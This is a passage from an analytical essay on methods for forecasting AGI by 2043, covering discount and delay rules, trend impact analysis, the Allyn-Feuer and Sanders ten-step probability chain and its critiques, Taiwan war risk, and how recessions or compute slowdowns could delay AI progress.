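| The same, with the original weights but no outsourcing | 10.8% |
| Proportional changes for all 28 scenarios, from a prior that ignores them | 24.5% |
| Any reading, if the prior already allows for all 28 in full | 24.8% |

The main difference between the two rules appears when every weight is halved. A signed average stays the same because only the weights' relative sizes matter, so a list of small worries and a list of grave ones can give the same result. An essayist who meant the weights to show only relative importance would have had no reason to choose between 0.7 and 0.35 for outsourcing, provided the other weights changed in proportion. Under the discount rule, however, halving a weight halves the reduction it causes, and halving them all raises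 the answer from 4.1% to 11.5%.

The tailwinds account for the 24.5%. If their weights are proportional increases, they multiply the prior by 5.9, while the headwinds divide it by 6.0. These effects nearly cancel out by coincidence, and the calculation is unsound because proportional increases can push a probability past 100%. If all 18 tailwinds happened and none of the headwinds did, the prior would rise 68-fold, to well over 1,000%. The headwinds don't create a similar problem, since a proportional reduction can't push a probability below zero.

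A safer way to handle a tailwind is to assume it in the prior and treat its absence as a headwind. For example, the essay gives a 75% chance that someone will develop a new form of AI as important as reinforcement learning. If AGI would be 60% less likely without it, a forecaster could start from a prior that assumes the new form of AI and multiply it by 1 − (0.25 × 0.6), or 0.85.

This works because the discount rule gives the same forecast however a scenario is worded, as long as the forecaster gives the same conditional probabilities. A usable weight must therefore be the answer to a definite question, such as "If this happens, by what proportion does the chance of AGI by 2043 fall, compared with a future in which it doesn't?" People may still answer badly, but they will be estimating the same quantity.

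### When a scenario only delays AGI

Few of the essay's headwinds would stop AI development for good. Investment usually returns after a recession, for example. It is more natural to estimate the effect of such events as a delay in years than as a percentage reduction in probability, and the delay rule converts the delay into that reduction.

Suppose an event delays AGI by d years. Without the event, AGI would have arrived in some year T, and with it AGI arrives in T + d. AGI then meets the 2043 deadline only if T was no later than 2043 − d. So the delay changes the forecast

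from P(AGI by 2043) to P(AGI by 2043 − d).

This assumes that the event begins before AGI arrives, since a recession can't delay something that already exists. The rule still holds for any event that begins by 2043 − d, because AGI that arrives before the event meets the deadline anyway. An event that begins later reduces the forecast less. A three-year delay that begins in January 2035 reduces the forecast to the chance of AGI by January 2040, while one that begins in January 2042 reduces it only to the chance of AGI by January 2042.

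How much a delay lowers a forecast depends on the arrival distribution, which is the forecaster's probability for each year. Two people might both give 24.8% for AGI by January 2043, with the first spreading that probability evenly over 2037 to 2042 and the second spreading it over 2028 to 2032. If a recession in 2027 delays AGI by three years, the first person's probability for 2040 to 2042 moves past the deadline, and their forecast falls to 12.4%. The second person's probability moves to 2031 to 2035, so their forecast stays at 24.8%.

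Real forecasts are more spread out. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely it was that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its definition covers only non-physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour. The median answer was 80%. If it does happen, they gave a 25% chance that it would be by the end of 2039 and a 50% chance by the end of 2050. Multiplying by the 80% and interpolating gives about 25% by January 2043 and 20% by January 2040. A three-year delay would therefore reduce their probability for January 2043 by about a fifth.

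Forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026 their median date for the first general AI system to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced" was November 2030, with a 75% chance by October 2036. The question is about an announcement, so it is closer to a forecast of capability than of wide use. These dates imply a yearly chance of arrival of about 11% between 2030 and 2036. If that rate continues, the probability is 83% by January 2040 and 88% by January 2043. The same three-year delay therefore lowers their probability of AGI by 2043 by about 6% in relative terms.

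Both groups' forecasts fall by roughly five percentage points. That cuts the experts' chance of AGI by 2043 by a fifth, while the Metaculus forecasters, who thought AGI very likely, now think it slightly less likely. The drop in the Metaculus forecast comes entirely from the minority of futures in which AGI was already going to arrive late.

To use a delay in the discount rule, one needs the proportional reduction

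r = 1 − P(AGI by 2043 − d) / P(AGI by 2043).

For a three-year delay, r is about 0.21 for the experts and 0.06 for Metaculus. The same "recession" weight therefore can't be right for both groups, even if they agree on how a recession affects AI research. If the experts had not already allowed for the three-year delay, a 20% chance of it would lower their forecast by about one percentage point.

The rule can also be applied in reverse to test the essay's weights. Under the essay's straight-line scaling, the prior rises by about 1.14 points a year, so halving it from 24.8% requires a delay of nearly 11 years. If the weights are proportional reductions, the 0.5 for a recession or slow growth is therefore a large claim, and the 0.7 for outsourcing would amount to a delay of about 15 years, nearly three quarters of the time between the essay and the deadline.

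### Trend impact analysis

Forecasters had worked out most of this procedure decades before the 2023 essay, in a method called trend impact analysis. It begins with a baseline forecast that assumes no surprises. The forecaster then lists possible events and estimates how likely each one is, how large its effect would be and when it would take effect. A computer uses these estimates to adjust the baseline. The Millennium Project (2024) listed the method among the contributions of Theodore Gordon, who also helped develop the cross-impact method.

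In *Real Time Delphi Study of Four Economic Variables*, Gordon (2020) applied it to American inflation, government and corporate bond yields, and stock market returns. A panel of about 30 actuaries and futurists suggested some 90 developments, which the project's overseers reduced to 28. For each development, the panel estimated the probability that it would occur before 2030, the timing of its peak effect, and the size of that effect on each variable. A panellist who expected inflation to be 5% without a development and 4.5% with it entered −0.5.

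The essay's weights lack this defined meaning. One development the panel considered was that machines would take over a third of today's jobs. On average, the panel gave it a 37% chance and expected it, at its peak, to lower inflation by 0.6 percentage points and raise stock market returns by 5.3 points. Anyone can dispute these figures and, in time, check them.

The computer then simulated the decade 100 times. For each year of each run, it used random numbers to decide which remaining developments occurred, and changed the forecast accordingly. Each of Gordon's runs is a possible future in which the recession either happens or does not, whereas the essay's random draws represent different opinions about the chance of a recession.

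Since the inputs are in the units of the forecast, a reader can check the result by hand. Adding each development's probability times its effect to the 2029 baseline inflation of 2.8% gives 15.4%, close to the median of 14.8% in Gordon's standard run. When Gordon made election violence certain instead of 23% likely, median inflation rose 5.4 points to 20.2%. The hand calculation gives a rise of only 3.4 points, and the difference is probably noise from using just 100 runs.

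A median inflation rate near 15% should arouse suspicion. Gordon had asked the panel directly what inflation would be in ten years, and the average "most likely" answer was 3.05%, with an average high estimate of 7.98%. The gap was also wide for the stock market, where the baseline was the panel's own most likely return, 7.1% by 2029. After the 28 developments, the median was −17.8%, below even the panel's average low estimate for ten years ahead, −14.1%.

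Double counting probably explains part of this. People who estimate stock market returns directly have usually allowed for some bad news already, and the method then subtracted it again, item by item. A most likely value may leave out improbable disasters, so some adjustment could be fair, but a result below the panel's own low estimate is hard to defend. The panel also found effects much harder to judge than probabilities. On average, 16 people estimated the probability of a development, but only six estimated the size of its effect.

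The method works for AGI with one change, because the unknown is a date. In each run, the computer would draw an arrival year from a forecast that assumes none of the listed events, then draw the events and their dates. Suppose it draws AGI in 2037. A recession in 2032 delays arrival by three years, to 2040. A war in 2038 then delays it by four more, to 2044, so in this run AGI arrives after the deadline. If the computer had drawn 2033 instead, the recession would have delayed arrival to 2036, and the war would have come too late to affect it. The forecast is the share of runs in which AGI arrives before 2043.

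This procedure applies the delay rule to many events at once and can include a permanent ban as a delay with no end. But Gordon acknowledges that its simplest form treats events as independent, so a war in one year does not change the chance of a recession in the next. A forecaster who wants to include such links needs the cross-impact method.

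## Can the factors be multiplied as a chain of necessary steps?

A forecaster can also begin with a list of everything that has to go right. This method, a chain of conditions, divides AGI by 2043 into necessary steps, estimates the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeed, and multiplies the results. With three steps,

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The formula is exact, so any dispute must be about the choice of steps or the numbers. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used ten steps in their contest entry and got a probability of 0.4%. At the time, Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had won prizes in forecasting competitions.

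They took the contest's definition to mean that AGI must be deployed at scale by 2043, doing most human work for less than $25 an hour.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

The third column shows the product of all the steps so far. The last column gives their estimates for the same steps by 2100.

| Step | Probability by 2043, given the earlier steps | Running product | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
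| Researchers invent algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% | Not needed |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% |
| Firms build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.06% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail AGI | 70% | 0.74% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% | 95% |
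| War does not derail AGI | 70% | 0.47% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail AGI | 90% | 0.42% | 95% |
| Severe depression does not derail AGI | 95% | 0.40% | 98% |

The cost step lowers the overall probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by a factor of at most about 100 in 15 years. AGI might need far less computation than a brain, or far more, so they combined a wide range of possible computing needs with their hardware forecast and got a probability of 16% for this step.

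They treated chips and power similarly, considering seven equally likely levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs that chipmakers cut into chips) to over a billion. They thought the industry was 98% likely to meet the smallest need and less than 1% likely to meet the largest, with an average of 46% across all seven.

The two forecasters' five social and political steps, which cover risks such as wars, laws and depressions, multiply to 37.7%. Removing all five raises the final answer only from 0.4% to about 1.1%, because the technical and production steps already eliminate nearly 99% of the probability.

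The five social and political steps matter much more to someone who is optimistic about the technology. A forecaster who gives the first five steps a combined 50% would reach 19% after applying them. If the 24.8% prior did not include these social and political steps, applying them would cut it to 9.4%.

### How a 40% chance of war becomes a 70% step

For the war step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline. Together these give a 30% chance of derailment (0.40 × 0.75), and therefore a 70% chance of avoiding it.

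Most of the 40% concerns Taiwan. In July 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance over 15 years is 1 − 0.86³, or 36%. An online crowd forecast from May 2023 gave a 40% chance of an invasion by 2035.

Polls of international relations scholars produced the highest figure, 71% over 15 years. Between 6% and 11% of the scholars predicted military conflict within a year, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated that share as a rough yearly probability. This step is doubtful because the share of experts who predict a war can differ from the probability that experts assign to one. If 7% predict a war, the other 93% might still put the chance at 1% or at 30%.

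The two forecasters leaned towards the lower estimates, with about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 37%. They settled on 40% because a country that saw a rival close to AGI might fear for its exports and its military standing, and attack while it still could.

The 75% depends largely on TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that made all of the most advanced AI chips at the time. In 2019, Taiwan had 92% of the world's leading-edge chip manufacturing. TSMC's chairman had warned that its factories would stop working after an invasion because they rely on constant supplies of materials, spare parts and software from Europe, Japan and the United States. Even a quick and bloodless conquest could therefore halt production.

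Production could move elsewhere, but slowly. In the public discussion of the paper, Sanders said that Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, would have to bid for space in Samsung's factories, adapt its designs to Samsung's process and work through the early manufacturing faults. Someone would also have to build new factories to replace TSMC's volume. He expected a delay of a few years. If AGI was otherwise due in the last five or ten years before the deadline, he thought such a delay had about a 50% chance of pushing it past 2043. Using 50% instead of 75% for that chance raises the probability of the war step from 70% to 80%.

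### Taiwan in 2026

The near-term risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan looks lower than it did in 2023. In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 12% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2028. A year later, The Straits Times reported in *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) that American officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, citing delays in China's military preparations and Beijing's interest in the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials expected the danger to rise from 2028 if the governing party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term.

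An anti-corruption campaign has reduced China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, from seven active members to two. In *Where There Is No Will*, Hõbepappel (2026) thought a commission so depleted was unlikely to launch an attack. He also raised the more worrying possibility that Xi Jinping removed his top general because the general considered an immediate attack infeasible and preferred a deadline of 2035.

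The superforecasters gave a 36% chance of war over a 15-year period. If 2027 passes without war, there will still be 15 years between January 2028 and January 2043, so at the same yearly risk the chance of war in that period would also be 36%.

A blockade may be the more important risk. In autumn 2025, 90 forecasters on the Metaculus page of casens (2022) gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade of Taiwan before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2035. The 2023 paper quoted 35% and 45% for roughly the same dates. A blockade could stop TSMC from importing materials or exporting chips even if no troops landed, but it could also end within weeks, so the 75% used for a severe war is probably too high for a blockade.

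American involvement would make a long war more likely. In a snapshot from 2024 or earlier, about 1,260 forecasters on Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond with military force?* (2022) put the chance of an American military response at 65%.

TSMC has been making advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, but most of its leading-edge capacity is still in Taiwan. Factories elsewhere shorten the delay a war would cause, which lowers the 75%, but they do not make war less likely.

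The table shows how these changes affect the war step. The last two rows use the delay rule's reductions for a three-year delay.

| Assumption | Chance of war or blockade | Chance that it pushes AGI past the deadline | Chance of avoiding derailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 paper | 40% | 75% | 70% |
| The same, with Sanders's later estimate of the effect | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Superforecasters' yearly risk, January 2028 to January 2043 | 36% | 75% | 73% |
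| Blockade before 2035, as damaging as a severe war | 70% | 75% | 48% |
| Blockade before 2035, a third as likely to push AGI past the deadline | 70% | 25% | 83% |
| Three-year delay, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2043 (expert panel's dates) | 40% | 21% | 92% |
| Three-year delay, with an 88% chance of AGI by 2043 (online forecasters' dates) | 40% | 6% | 98% |

Estimates of the chance of avoiding derailment range from about 50% to nearly 100%. The spread comes more from different judgements about how long a war or blockade would disrupt chip supplies, and about when AGI would otherwise arrive, than from newer forecasts of war.

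### The assumption that AGI arrives late

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AGI by 2043 was so difficult that, if it came by then, it would more likely than not come in the last five years before the deadline. Even a short delay would then often push it past 2043. They advised readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially.

Early arrival lowers both numbers in the war step. If AGI is on course for January 2032, a war has only about five years to start, so the superforecasters' figure for Taiwan is 14% instead of 36%. The war would also have to delay AGI by 11 years to push it past January 2043, and few of the listed disruptions would last that long. Pandemics and depressions would also have less time to occur and leave more time to recover.

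This makes it risky to use the 37.7% in another forecast. The figure comes from a view in which AGI arrives just before the deadline, but most people who assign a high probability to AGI by 2043 also expect it well before then.

### Does every step have to succeed?

AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, argued in the public discussion that the estimate requires too many things to go right together. He compared the problem to adding five independent quantities, each with an even chance of being above its average. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, or about 3%, but their total has a 50% chance of being above average because a large surplus in one can make up for shortfalls in the others.

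Algorithms and computing power can substitute for each other. A program that needs a thousand times less computation can run cheaply on ordinary chips and needs fewer factories and power stations. Better AI can also get useful work out of worse robots. If progress in one area can compensate for failure in another, multiplying the factors as if each were necessary will give too low a probability.

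Sanders replied that the probabilities were conditional. His estimate for chip production, for example, assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and he would have given a much lower figure otherwise. Christiano thought this missed the point, and he seems right. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the correct chance that all ten steps happen, but it cannot show that all ten are necessary.

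The paper does allow for some substitution within a step. The cost step covers algorithms that are much more or much less efficient than the brain, and the production step averages over large and small needs for chips. Christiano acknowledged the range in the cost step, but could not see what the 60% for algorithms was supposed to measure. Sanders explained that it was the chance of having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. That explanation leaves a risk of double counting, since an algorithm that needs too much computing power could fail both the algorithms step and the cost step.

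Christiano also questioned the war step. He pointed out that some things can go wrong without preventing AGI by 2043, and asked why the forecast should be multiplied by the chance that they don't go wrong. Sanders had a good answer. The 70% is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, so it includes futures with wars that do too little damage or come too late to cause such a delay.

They agreed that their main disagreement was about how much AI will speed up its own development. If AI takes over much of the research, it could improve algorithms, chips and robots at the same time. Sanders expected that the tasks AI still did badly would slow down the rest. He also thought even human-level AI that cost as much as human workers would change little at first, since companies could already hire many more people for AI research and choose not to.

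### Events that could help

The chain has five steps in which something could derail AGI, but none in which an unexpected event could put it back on schedule. One critic suggested adding three such events: an international race to build AGI, an expensive but brilliant AI that makes the missing breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. The critic gave each a 5% chance of putting AGI back on schedule in a world that would otherwise miss the 2043 deadline.

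The chance of at least one such rescue is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Since about 99% of futures in the original chain are not on course even before any derailment, the forecast becomes

(0.99 × 14%) + (0.01 × 38%) ≈ 14%.

Three small additions therefore raise the answer about 35-fold. The critic recognised that 5% might be too generous, because a world that fails the technical steps may be decades away from AGI, and one that passes them may have only months to spare. Even at 1% each, the answer is about 3%, eight times the original. Sanders accepted that he and his co-author had given these possibilities no explicit probability, and called it very reasonable to include them.

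A war over Taiwan could speed up AGI, because governments might respond by investing heavily in AI and chip factories. Another commenter estimated about a 20% chance that such a war would make AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if it began by 2030.

Suppose that, out of all severe wars, 75% push AGI past the deadline, 20% double its chance of arriving in time, and 5% have no effect. The war step becomes

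0.60 + 0.40 × (0.20 × 2 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.78,

instead of 0.70. If the wars that help multiply the chance of AGI by ten instead of two, the result is 1.42, so that the possibility of war raises the forecast. A tenfold increase is impossible for someone who starts at 50%, but not for someone who starts at 1%. A very low forecast leaves little to lose from disruption and much to gain from it.

### Conditioning on the wrong world

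Some critics accepted the chain but doubted that its probabilities fully assumed the earlier steps had happened. They argued that by the time the war step applies, the world is already on course for a massive expansion of chip production. Many of the new factories would presumably be outside Taiwan, so an invasion would do less harm than it would have done in 2023. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the war estimate might be too high because he and Allyn-Feuer had based it too closely on the current distribution of factories.

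The order of events causes a related problem. If the first five steps succeed just before 2043, little time remains for a war or pandemic to derail anything, yet the last five steps imply a 62% chance of derailment. Sanders clarified that the derailments come before AGI. In his reading, the first five steps give the chance of AGI if nothing disrupts progress, and the last five give the chance that nothing disrupts a world on course for AGI.

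That reading of the chain is coherent, and it makes the last five steps a version of the discount rule. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument that AGI itself makes war more likely, because if the war has to come before AGI, a rival power must be reacting to something less advanced. Sanders answered that expensive AGI would probably exist for some time before it became cheap enough to do most human work, and that the danger of war would rise during that interval. The war estimate then depends on the length of the interval, which is not an input to the chain.

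### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several commenters said the paper committed the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone commits it by dividing an outcome into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying these into a very small number without properly considering how the stages are linked or what other routes exist. Even ten probabilities of 90% multiply to 35%.

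The standard example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. But a candidate who has survived five stages has shown strength that should raise the estimate for the sixth. Probabilities of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% would have given 14%.

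Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed this example themselves and argued that they had avoided both errors. They said they had adjusted each probability, sometimes up and sometimes down, to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded, and had kept the steps general enough to cover many routes to AGI. The rescue scenarios that Sanders later accepted are evidence against the second claim.

They also tested whether the method can produce a high number by applying the same chain to 2100, which gave 41%. The combined probability of the technical and production steps rises from 1.06% to 57%, and that of the social and political steps rises from 37.7% to 72%. With more time, a war or depression can delay AGI for decades without preventing it, and slow learning no longer matters. Sanders guessed about 3% for 2053.

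The 41% shows that a long chain doesn't have to end near zero. It is weaker evidence for the 0.4%, because the same two people chose both sets of numbers. If they underestimated how much success in one step raises the probability of the next, the error would matter most in the 2043 chain, where the probabilities are low, and much less in the 2100 chain, where no step is below 75%.

One commenter thought it premature to call the method a fallacy because Yudkowsky had supported the idea with only two examples. Businesses routinely multiply the share of visitors who click on an advertisement by the share of those who then buy, and their forecasts work fairly well. But a shop can measure each rate on thousands of customers, including the rate among people who have already passed the earlier stages. AGI forecasters have no comparable data on, for example, how often people succeed in building the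 robots once the algorithms have been invented.

### When the steps depend on one another

Anyone who reads the last five probabilities as unconditional can justify multiplying them only if the risks are independent. The chances of derailment are 30% for regulation, 10% for AI-caused delay, 30% for war, 10% for pandemics and 5% for depression, which add up to 85%. If no two ever occurred in the same future, the chance of avoiding them all would be 15%. If they overlapped as much as possible, all five would fall within the same 30% of futures, and the chance of avoiding them all would be 70%.

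The five figures alone are therefore consistent with any combined probability from 15% to 70%, and assuming independence gives 37.7%. Multiplying a 24.8% prior that ignores these risks by that range gives 3.7% to 17.4%. The paper's own forecast would vary little in absolute terms, from about 0.2% to 0.7%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders showed how much dependence between factors can matter when they estimated the production step. They gave a 51% chance of making enough wafers and a 57% chance of building enough power stations. Multiplying the two would give 29%, but they considered the two needs together and got 46%, because a version of AGI that needs few chips also needs little power.

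They treated the social risks differently. Sanders said that they had estimated each one assuming the others did not occur, and that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century seemed fairly independent. Another commenter disagreed, citing the links between the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War.

Forecasters can estimate such links with the cross-impact method. They give each event a probability, then estimate for each pair how the probability of one would change if the other happened. These estimates must be consistent with the initial probabilities. For example, suppose war and regulation each derail AGI in 30% of futures. If regulation is more than 30% likely to derail AGI after a war, it must be less than 30% likely to do so without one.

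The table works through this pair while keeping the other three risks independent.

| Chance that regulation derails AGI if a war does | Chance that regulation derails AGI if no war does | Chance of avoiding both | Chance of avoiding all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (war makes governments race) | 39% | 43% | 33% |
| 30% (no link) | 30% | 49% | 38% |
| 60% (war makes governments impose controls) | 17% | 58% | 45% |

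A positive correlation between war and strict regulation raises the probability of AGI by 2043, because the two then tend to occur in the same futures. If a war has already prevented AGI by 2043, strict regulation can't lower the chance any further.

With more than two events, analysts usually use a computer simulation. The program picks an event at random, uses that event's probability to decide whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events to match. A run ends when every event has been decided. As in trend impact analysis, the forecast is the share of runs in which AGI arrives by 2043.

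This method requires many judgements, one for the effect of each event on each of the others. Five events need 20, and the 28 scenarios in the srhoades10 essay would need 756. The judgements also cover only pairs of events, so they would miss cases where, for example, a war and a depression together might lead to a ban that neither would cause alone.

### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Alex Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk – Parameter Uncertainty in AI Future Forecasting* addresses uncertainty in the inputs to a chain. Schukraft listed it among the winners of the contest's $25,000 third prizes. It concerns the chance of an AI catastrophe, not the date of AGI, but the mathematics applies to any chain.

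His argument follows one about alien life. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy, taken across our uncertainty, can be large even if the galaxy is most likely empty, because a few very favourable possibilities raise it. Similarly, the average of a product of uncertain probabilities can be far above its typical value.

If each step in a chain of three has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, with both equally likely, then each step averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. If the three uncertainties are independent, 12.5% is also the average of all the possible products. But half of those products are below 1%, and the average is high mainly because, in one case in eight, all three steps are at 90% and the product is 73%.

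For a single forecast, the average is the right number to report. Sanders made this point when a commenter asked for a margin of error around the 0.4%, replying that AGI either arrives by 2043 or doesn't, and that the probability already expresses the uncertainty. Bates combined survey answers using the geometric mean of the odds, which helps describe the typical view but can understate the chance of an outcome that a minority of respondents consider very likely.

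Multiplying the averages, however, gives the right answer only if the errors are independent. Suppose the three steps are either all at 90% or all at 10%, because they depend on the same unknown, such as how much AI will speed up research. Each step still averages 50%, but the average product is now (73% + 0.1%)/2, or 36.5%, nearly three times the 12.5% obtained by multiplying the averages. After rereading Bates's essay, Sanders concluded that its greater error was treating the stages as independent.

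The same problem affects the ten-step chain. Someone who is too pessimistic about algorithms is probably also too pessimistic about costs and robots, since all three depend on the pace of AI research. A reader who is 90% confident in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4%, and gives the remaining 10% to a rival forecast of 25%, should put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 2.9%. That is close to the 3% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought was hard to justify.

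## How much would a recession or a fall in AI investment delay AGI?

The 2023 essay gives a 36% chance of severe recession or long-lasting slow growth, but 36% is not the probability of any event. The essayist put the chance of a mild recession within 20 years at 90%, of a severe one at 20%, and of secular stagnation at 50%. Secular stagnation here means that the slow growth of rich countries continues and spreads until it holds back innovation. The essayist then averaged the three, with weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3:

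(0.1 × 90%) + (0.6 × 20%) + (0.3 × 50%) = 36%.

If mild recession, severe recession and stagnation are independent, the chance of at least one of them is 96%. Without mild recession, the chance is 60%.

The scenario's own weight of 0.5 then multiplies the whole average, so the effective weights are 0.05 for a mild recession, 0.15 for stagnation and 0.3 for a severe recession. If these are proportional reductions in the chance of AGI by 2043, then under the delay rule and the essay's straight-line scaling, a mild recession would delay AGI by about one year, stagnation by a little over three years, and a severe recession by six and a half. The last figure looks high, since few recessions last even two years. Weighted by their probabilities, the three reductions would lower the 24.8% prior to 20.6%.

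Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered only depressions, and they based their 5% chance of derailment on the Great Depression, which they counted as the only slump in about 200 years of American history that slowed technology. Applications for US utility patents, which cover inventions, fell by over 40% and did not return to their earlier peak until the 1960s, although people kept inventing throughout the 1930s.

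One depression in 200 years is weak evidence for a yearly rate. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, gives 2/202, or about 1% a year instead of 0.5%. The chance of a depression within 20 years is then 18%, and if half of depressions delay AGI past 2043, the chance of derailment is 9%, which is still a modest reduction in the forecast. The assumption of 50% is harder to defend, because it depends on how long a depression would delay AGI, which the two forecasters did not estimate.

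### From investors to laboratories

AI companies pay for research with revenue, investors' money and loans. They spend much of this money on chips and data centres, which they use to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A slump delays AGI only if it reduces this funding, the companies then add less compute than they otherwise would, and the shortfall slows their research. Chips that companies have already bought keep working, so when spending falls, total compute usually still grows, but more slowly.

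A stock sell-off in November 2026 shows how a fall in AI investment could begin. On November 3, American voters backed limits on data centres in the midterm elections. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the sell-off that followed, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) reports that investors worried about construction delays, financing and the returns on AI spending. The price of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, rose to a record.

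The damage was very uneven. Baker (2026) reports in *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?* that shares in CoreWeave fell 15.4% over the week and those in the chipmaker Micron fell 22%, while Amazon rose 7.9%, Alphabet 2.1% and Microsoft 1.7%. Oracle, the only one of the largest cloud companies without a hugely profitable business outside AI, fell 11.2%.

The companies with the strongest finances can keep building when lenders pull back, which would limit the delay to AGI. Their smaller rivals depend on borrowing and would have to cut back sooner. If a crash bankrupted several of them, the survivors might be able to buy their data centres cheaply. A deep recession would pose a greater risk of delay than a collapse in AI shares alone, because it would also reduce the advertising and retail income that pays for much of the research.

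The essayist similarly worried in 2023 that a worse economy might reduce the budgets of the few companies that had both a large research division and the willingness to spend spare profits on basic AI research. DeepMind, for example, had expenses of $1.7 billion in 2021. But the essayist expected cheaper computing to let smaller companies, and even individuals, take up some of the work.

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States expected to add in 2028. If capacity would otherwise double that year, losing 30% of the additions and never making them up would set the build-out back by only about three months. Capacity would end the year at 1.7 times its starting level, which it would otherwise have reached about three months earlier.

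### What happens when compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI capability, as measured by METR's time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady exponential rate.

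They assumed that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. After a short adjustment, growth in the time horizon is therefore proportional to growth in compute:

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + k) × growth in compute.

Here γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon when the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and k is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of growth in compute. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast and takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

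Whitfill and colleagues estimated dates by taking OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030 and assuming that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. An AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would have on the old trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

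This projection is based on OpenAI's expectation that its spending would grow more slowly. It does not include a recession, so a slump would add to the delay.

The model is more useful for estimating how much a slowdown would delay progress than for predicting calendar dates. METR's result for the Mythos preview suggests that progress has been faster than the model's trend, and a month of software work is a much lower bar than AGI.

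The evidence for that relationship is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. After allowing for differences between families and tests, a straight line relating the logarithm of compute to the logarithm of time horizon, with the same slope for both families, explained about 91% of the remaining variation. The largest models fell slightly below the line. If that reflects diminishing returns to compute, slowdowns cause longer delays. In a version of the forecasting model with diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

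### Can cheaper chips and better algorithms make up the loss?

Whitfill and colleagues' delay estimate already includes falling hardware prices. They converted OpenAI's projected spending into compute by assuming that the computing power each dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. A forecaster who shortens their estimate because hardware is getting cheaper would count the same improvement twice.

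Whitfill and colleagues estimated from their data that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. In their model, even progress that fast can't make up for much lost investment, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, and a shortage of compute slows algorithmic progress too.

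If researchers' ideas matter more than experiments, the loss is smaller. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that k is about 0.95 for OpenAI, so compute and algorithms contribute almost equally to progress. If compute growth halves but algorithms keep improving at the old rate, growth in the time horizon falls by only about a quarter.

In a version of the model where human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress and their numbers keep growing as before, halving the growth of compute reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45%, only a little less than in the main model. A slump would probably slow hiring too, since the same investors pay for chips and salaries.

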